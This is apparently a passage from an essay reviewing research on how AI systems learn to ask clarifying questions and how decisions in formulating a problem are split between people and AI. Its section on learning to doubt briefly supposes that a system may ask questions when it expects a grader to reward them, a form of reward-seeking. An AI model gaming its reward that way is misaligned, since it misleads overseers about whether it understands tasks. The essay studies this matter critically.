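Extra questions can also make an agent less successful. When Deng and colleagues allowed different numbers of questions per task, success peaked at a moderate number and then levelled off or fell. They suggest that irrelevant exchanges distract the agent.

### Learning to suit simulated users

Real people are too slow and expensive to answer the thousands of questions that training requires, so all these methods use simulated users. If a simulated user reveals the whole goal in response to "Can you tell me more?", the system can earn a high reward without learning to ask anything specific. Deng and colleagues prevented this with a simulator that gives task details only in reply to a specific and relevant question. Such a simulator may be too strict, because a real customer might answer a vague question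 with the fact the system needs.

Training with simulated users who answer unreliably can teach a system that questions are useless, although confused users may need them most. Li and colleagues replaced their usual simulated user with a 3-billion-parameter model, whose answers matched the user's intention in only one of the eight cases they checked. The system trained with it asked questions about 46 per cent of ambiguous requests, compared with 87 per cent for the system trained with the usual simulated user.

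Skills learned from simulated users can still work with people. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained Qwen3-8B to ask about details missing from requests for pictures, rewarding it for the share of those details it recovered. They then had 76 people use the system in 456 sessions to reproduce reference images. With the trained model, people's pictures matched the reference images significantly better than with the untrained one, and people answered fewer questions and spent less time. This is the best evidence against the worry about simulated users, but the reference image settled what each person was supposed to want, and an office manager asking for faster elevators has no equivalent.

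### Graders that accept only one reading

When a reward is based on the right answer, any mistake in the answer key carries over into the reward. Suppose whoever wrote the key for the delivery question assumed the manager wanted the average and entered "3". The system asks what the figure is for and learns that the manager will promise it to customers. The frozen model's probability for "3" then falls from 0.6 to 0.1. The gain is log(0.1/0.6), or −1.79. CIGAsk raises this to its lower limit of −0.5 and multiplies it by 0.3, so the system loses 0.15 points for asking the question that exposed the misreading.

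Labels for ambiguity are no more certain. Zhang and colleagues used a collection of Google search questions. Its annotators had found several distinct answers for about 10 per cent of the training questions and 42 per cent of the development questions. A later project that looked specifically for ambiguity found it in about 56 per cent. A system rewarded according to these labels would learn to ask for clarification more or less often depending on how hard the annotators had looked for ambiguity.

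Zhang and colleagues partly avoid this by keeping every annotator's interpretation instead of taking a majority vote. A question then also earns credit for helping annotators whose interpretation is in the minority. This works only for interpretations that at least one annotator thought of.

### Learning to ask without learning to doubt

These rewards treat the user's hidden request as correct, so they give the system no reason to question it. If an AskBench-style conversation about the slow elevators had the number of floors and the budget as checkpoints, a model that asked whether the tenants were bored would lose 0.8 points for missing both. CLARITI would count the same question as unanswerable unless the original report mentioned boredom. Either system could become very good at collecting the specifications for a new elevator without learning to ask whether the building needs one. A system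 may also learn to ask questions when it expects a grader to reward them, which would be a form of reward-seeking.

Training on false claims comes closer to teaching a model to doubt what it is told. After such training, Zhao and colleagues' model corrected every false claim in 89 per cent of cases before answering, up from 19 per cent. But its accuracy on these questions rose only from 44 to 55 per cent, while the version trained on missing information reached 63 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84 per cent without either kind of training.

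The training in *CLEAT* also helped less with false claims than with missing information. It raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on AskBench from 38.7 to 48.4 per cent for incomplete questions and from 57.2 to 61.3 per cent for questions containing false claims. The larger Qwen3-14B, without this training, scored lower than the trained 4B model on incomplete questions (43.6 per cent) but higher on those with false claims (63.6 per cent).

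Most of these false claims would also lead to solution errors if the system accepted them. In one example, the system has to choose the natural order for "awful" and "huge", and the user wrongly says that adjective order depends on word length. A system that believed this would still be answering the right question, but incorrectly.

### Whether training helps when nothing is missing

None of these methods has been shown to reduce wrong-problem errors on requests that are complete and contain no false statements, such as the car-wash question. The closest evidence is AMAO's gain from tuning. Part of that gain came from descriptions with errors that could be corrected from the text itself, but language models had inserted those errors.

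Contradictory requests are an intermediate case because they contain all the text the user meant to write, but someone still has to say which part is right. Contradictions make up 22 per cent of the gaps in *HiL-Bench*. One example is a request for statistics on schools in northern California that names schools in the south. Trinh and colleagues report that reinforcement learning based on Ask-F1 improved both the questions and the task success of a 32-billion-parameter model, and that the gains carried over between database and software tasks. Ask-F1 scores contradictions together with missing and ambiguous facts, so a higher score does not by itself show that a model has got better at noticing contradictions.

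Models from the leading laboratories have become better at asking for clarification, but the cause is unclear. Claude Fable 5.2 scores about twice as high on *HiL-Bench* as Claude Opus 4.6. Training on clarification could explain this, but so could a generally better understanding of tasks. OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra asks focused questions does not identify a cause either.

A direct test would give the same model requests that need no further information, before and after clarification training. Some would be pairs like the car-wash and gift-card questions. Others would ask for a solution that the accompanying records show to be a mistake, like the module that retries payments. After training, the model should solve the right problem more often without objecting more often to sound requests.

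## Deciding which parts of the formulation stay with people

Training can teach a system to ask what the task is, but someone must still have the authority to answer. A formulation contains several decisions, and a system can make some of them well, so the rule "keep people in charge of the problem" is too coarse to settle who should have that authority.

### Five decisions and four questions

Whoever formulates a problem decides whose interests count, what the goal is, which constraints bind, what measure stands for success, and when to stop. One way to divide the work is to ask four questions about each decision:

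1. Who has the information it needs?
2. Would reasonable people who knew all the facts still disagree about it?
3. Can anybody undo a mistake, and at what cost?
4. Who will have to answer for it?

A system can make a decision itself if it has the information, no reasonable person would object, and a mistake would be easy to undo. If information is missing, the system should ask whoever has it. If people disagree about what matters, someone with the authority to decide has to do so, although the system can work out the consequences of each option. If a mistake would be irreversible, a person should approve the decision before the system acts on it. If nobody is willing to take responsibility for a decision, the work shouldn't start.

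### A delivery schedule

Suppose the online shop owns two vans, and the manager asks an agent to plan tomorrow's deliveries. The manager is responsible for the whole schedule, so the table covers only the other three questions.

| Decision | Who has the information | Do reasonable people disagree? | Can someone undo a mistake? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose interests count | The manager and the drivers | Sometimes: customers like evening deliveries and drivers don't | Slowly, if drivers resign | The manager |
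| Goal | The manager | A little: punctuality costs driving time | Yes, the next day | The manager, from options the agent has costed |
| Constraints | Mostly the shop's records, but drivers know which streets close on market day | Rarely | Usually | The agent, after asking the drivers |
| Measure of success | The shop's records | A little | Yes, after a month's figures | The agent proposes and the manager approves |
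| When to stop planning | The agent | No | Yes | The agent |

The agent can make the manager's choice of goal much easier by asking about a specific trade-off instead of asking "What are your priorities?" Suppose it finds one plan that delivers 96 of 100 parcels on time with 8 hours of driving, and another that delivers 92 on time with 6.5 hours. The first plan takes 90 more minutes of driving and delivers four more parcels on time, which is 22.5 minutes for each extra parcel. The manager then only has to say whether having one more parcel delivered on time is worth 22.5 minutes of a driver's time.

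Mistakes that are easy to undo on any one day can still add up. If the cheapest route always leaves the same village until last, no single day's plan will look wrong, but the villagers may stop ordering. The manager should look at who gets the late parcels over a month, as well as how many parcels are late.

### Hospital places

In a second invented case, a hospital has one place left this week for a planned operation, and three patients are waiting for it.

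| Patient | Years of good health gained by operating now | Weeks waited | Severity of illness (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 30 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 12 | 9 |

The place goes to A if the goal is the greatest benefit, to B if it is to treat people in turn, and to C if it is to treat the sickest first. Each goal is a sensible reading of "allocate the place fairly". Better forecasts would not show which goal to choose, because the figures in the table are already correct.

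| Decision | Who has the information | Do reasonable people disagree? | Can someone undo a mistake? | Who decides and answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose interests count | Patients, doctors and the public | Yes, for example about people who can't get a referral | Not for a patient who has got worse | The hospital's board |
| Goal | No single source | Yes | Not for that patient | The board, which publishes its reasons |
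| Constraints | Records hold beds and staff hours; patients know when they can come | Rarely | Usually, until the day of the operation | The system drafts them, and the ward manager confirms |
| Measure of success | Doctors know what a score leaves out | Yes | Hardly, because a biased score can go unnoticed for years | The board, after doctors have tested it |
| When to stop | The doctor who last saw the patient | Sometimes | Yes, until the operation | The doctor can reopen a ranking, and the board sets a date to review the rules |

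The system can still forecast each patient's benefit, fit operations into the theatre timetable, and show the board who would have been treated last year under each goal. The measure is the part people are most likely to hand over by accident, because it looks technical. The designers of the health-risk program accidentally made a choice about fairness when they used cost as the measure of illness.

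### The case for keeping formulation with people

The main argument, as the hospital example shows, is that when people disagree about values, the request doesn't contain the answer, so a more capable system can't extract it. Such a system might predict, perhaps accurately, which goal the board would choose. But when the board itself chooses, a patient who loses the place can ask for its reasons and campaign for a different rule. If the system relies on a prediction of its choice, the patient has nobody to hold to account.

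People also make these choices without noticing. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), Samir Passi and Solon Barocas describe six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team. The company sold car dealers the details of people who might want a car loan, and it wanted to improve the quality of these leads. "Quality" could have meant several things, but the team came to treat the problem as one of predicting credit scores. Passi and Barocas found that such choices are negotiable and that teams rarely make them with ethics explicitly in mind, even though different formulations can raise very different ethical concerns. They argue that a project's fairness often depends as much on the formulation as on the finished model, so an auditor who examines only the model can miss the source of a problem.

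The other argument is that people know facts the system doesn't have. Drivers know about the market, for example, but no file mentions it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people most often interrupted the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to supply missing technical context or corrections, which accounted for 32 per cent of interruptions.

What the user knows also seems to affect the result. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A language model rated each user's expertise in the task, not in programming. An accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts must enforce counts as an expert. After adjusting for the kind and value of the work, 15 per cent of sessions with novices ended in verified success, against 28 to 33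 per cent for users rated intermediate or higher. The expertise rating and the verdict on success came from the same transcript, and the rating depended partly on whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. A session that went badly could therefore have made its user look less expert. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the problem may be enough.

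### The case for handing more of it over

People are bad at formulating problems. The corrosion engineer brought his statistician the wrong numbers, sales executives thought that companies' main problem was sales, and the data scientists Passi and Barocas studied settled a question of fairness without treating it as one. A school governor with a catering business may formulate the lunch problem to suit himself. Anyone who wants to keep formulation with people has to compare the system with people like these, not with fully informed and impartial ones.

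A long piece of work also involves hundreds of small choices about what to find out next, and AI systems have become good at making them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* examines 129 moments in real sessions when someone at the company pursued a direction that turned out to be a detour. Researchers showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate model, which could see how the session ended, preferred the AI's suggestion to the person's 51 per cent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 per cent for the best of April 2026. Because the researchers chose moments when the person had gone astray, the figures don't show that the models have better judgment overall, but they do show that a system could often have helped when people most needed it.

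In another project described there, agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours and designed every experiment themselves. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

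Requiring people to make the decisions also has drawbacks. Every question to the hospital board delays somebody's operation. A manager who must approve forty choices a day will soon approve them all without reading them, and will then be responsible for decisions they didn't really make.

### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the most careful comparison of AI systems with experts at choosing what to investigate. It defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but measures only the last two.

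The eight tasks come from AI research, such as choosing data to train a model on. The model under test only describes experiments. A separate coding agent, the same one in every run, carries them out on a single graphics processor and reports back, so that programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. Each run has up to 40 hours of processor time. The researchers also recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, who worked through the same coding agent. They used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard.

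The score, or multiplier, is the expert's computing time divided by the model's. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a result and the model needs 20 to reach the same result, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost an average of 282 dollars, compared with 9,123 for the experts, whose salaries account for much of the difference. Among the leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

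So Claude Opus 5.5 uses experimental time more efficiently than very good researchers, once somebody has set the problem and the measure. In the hospital example, the board kept both of those decisions. Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the measure on four tasks. They told the models that a score existed but not how to calculate it, and withheld the data for checking progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both models invented their own measures in almost every run. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly took its test data from its own training data, and the resulting scores often predicted the real ones poorly.

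Neither drop is statistically significant with only four tasks. The experts had the measure throughout, so we don't know how much worse they would have done without it. Still, the multiplier fell by roughly half, which is about what one would expect if choosing a measure were a large part of the difficulty.

### Choosing the question itself

Evidence on choosing whole questions is less favourable to AI. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026), 19 models proposed studies of American politics, each pairing a causal question with a way of answering it. Graders who didn't know which was which compared these proposals with condensed versions of highly cited papers by the political economist Jim Snyder. They judged GPT-4's research designs better than Snyder's only 9 per cent of the time, but almost all the leading models released since January 2026 beat him on design. The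 graders still mostly judged Snyder's questions more important than the models'.

Snyder's best-known papers are a high standard, so a model's questions can rank below theirs and still be better than those of most researchers. The human graders also did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers wonder whether the quality of a question in such a field is a meaningful target, or whether people value a question partly because a person asked it.

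Anthropic met the same difficulty in building TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, so it looked for pairs on which experienced researchers did agree. It estimates that other researchers would match the benchmark's answers 77 per cent of the time. The best model matched them 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Agreement with experts is a doubtful measure of a good question, since a question may be valuable because experts overlooked it. *IdeaTaste* (2026) partly addresses this. It compares models' proposals with the research that people later published, and a mismatch could just mean that the model found something people missed. But experts who didn't know which work came from AI rated the models' mismatched proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed than human papers that also didn't match.

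These studies suggest that systems should have wide freedom over experiments and less over questions. Some of the reasons for that division won't last. A gap in skill may close within months, as it did for research designs, and drivers can write down what they know about market day. But the hospital board's authority over its waiting list doesn't depend on doing the job better than a machine, so progress in AI is no reason to end it.

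### Working on the formulation together

People and AI systems could also formulate problems together. The best test of this is still a 2024 trial by Shin and colleagues. Designers who used GPT-4o, now a very old model, produced no better problem statements than those who worked alone. The 280 participants worked alone, received frames written by the model, talked freely with it, or followed a nine-step procedure in which it supplied material at each step. One problem concerned an office whose tradition of eating lunch together was breaking down as the staff grew. Fifteen designers who understood reframing well rated the problem statements.

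The way people used the model made no significant difference either. One participant complained that the model's suggestions were practical but didn't account for the employees' need for lunch to stay casual and spontaneous.

Among people who used the model, those who understood reframing better produced more novel frames than the rest and felt more in control. Shin and colleagues conclude that the model widened the gap in competence. This is plausible, since it takes some skill to recognise a generic suggestion and discard it, but the evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Participants counted as experts if they answered at least three of five quiz questions correctly, and only 18 experts worked alone, so the study could easily have missed a similar gap among people working without the model.

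Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with a current model. A new trial should include people who know the situation firsthand, because crowdsourced designers who have twenty minutes and a one-paragraph description of another person's lunch lack the facts that make people useful in formulating the problem.

AI can also draft models for a group to discuss when using problem structuring methods. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure for environmental planning in which a language model extracts goals, possible actions and uncertainties from people's own descriptions and suggests other perspectives. It then combines everything into one model and writes it as a program. People check each step. The researchers tried the procedure with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant on two hypothetical cases and got acceptable results after a few rounds of correction.

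One case, about how much pollution a community should release into a lake, is a standard exercise with a published solution that the model may have seen in training. The other, about a wind-power producer's bids in an electricity market, was partly a check against that possibility. Neither case involved a group of people with a stake in the outcome, so the trial shows that the procedure can save modellers some work, but not whether a real group would accept the result.

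A draft like this could narrow a discussion too early, as the departing caterer's offer did at the school. If a model writes "the anglers' view" of the lake, a planning group may also believe it has heard from the anglers. It would be safer to interview people first and then use the model to look for contradictions between their accounts and for interests that nobody in the room represents.

### What developers tell their models to do

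In everyday use, the developer's instructions to the model already determine, in part, which decisions the model makes and which it leaves to people. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, says they should look past the literal wording of a request to the intention behind it. They should also weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the burden of asking, which is similar to the rule for when a question is worth asking. The versions published in 2025 add that a model should briefly point out when a conversation seems to be leading away from the user's longer-term goals, and then respect the user's decision.

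Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude gives similar guidance. Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too freely, attend to the standards a person expects but doesn't state, and respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview. On long tasks, where waiting for a reply can cause long delays, it should look for ways to keep working, such as making its choices visible and reversible. The best time to pause is just before a potentially destructive action.

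Under either set of instructions, a system asked to schedule the slow elevators should mention the mirrors, then write the schedule if the owner still wants it. That seems right for a request that mainly affects the person making it. It works less well for the hospital, where an administrator makes the request but the people on the waiting list have the most at stake. Both companies tell their models to avoid harming third parties, but that doesn't give the patients a say in the goal. Checkland and Poulter warn that whoever commissions a study should never be its only issue owner. The hospital has to act on that warning, because the model has no way to reach the patients and consult them.

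### How often a coding agent stops to ask

Anthropic's study of autonomy, published in February 2026, is the largest set of field data on what happens in practice, which written instructions don't show. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. According to the software company Cosmic, Claude Code asked questions in 16.4 per cent of turns on the most complex goals, and people interrupted it in 7.1 per cent.

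These were the commonest reasons for the agent to stop:

| Reason | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only about one in eight of the agent's stops was to clarify the request. Choosing between approaches can be part of the formulation, for example when one approach is cheaper and another more reliable, but many of the choices it stopped to offer must have been purely technical. A language model classified the reasons for stopping, and Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Nobody measured how often the agent should have asked a question but didn't, which is the figure needed to detect wrong-problem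 errors.

The people using the agent did most of the formulation themselves. In its study of expertise, Anthropic separated planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) from execution decisions (code and commands). On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions. The agent made the other 30 per cent or so of the planning decisions, and the averages don't show whether those were harmless to leave to it.

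Supervision also changes with experience. New users let the agent run without approving each action in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Watching and stepping in works well in programming, where people can test the result. It would work badly for the hospital, because people couldn't tell by looking at a ranking whether it was based on the right goal.

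Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* has since announced a default setting on several plans that lets the agent work longer on its own. A default like this applies equally to choosing a file name and choosing a goal. A manager who wants to keep certain decisions should therefore list them in the request, for example by telling the delivery agent to plan the routes as it likes but to ask before changing a promised delivery time.
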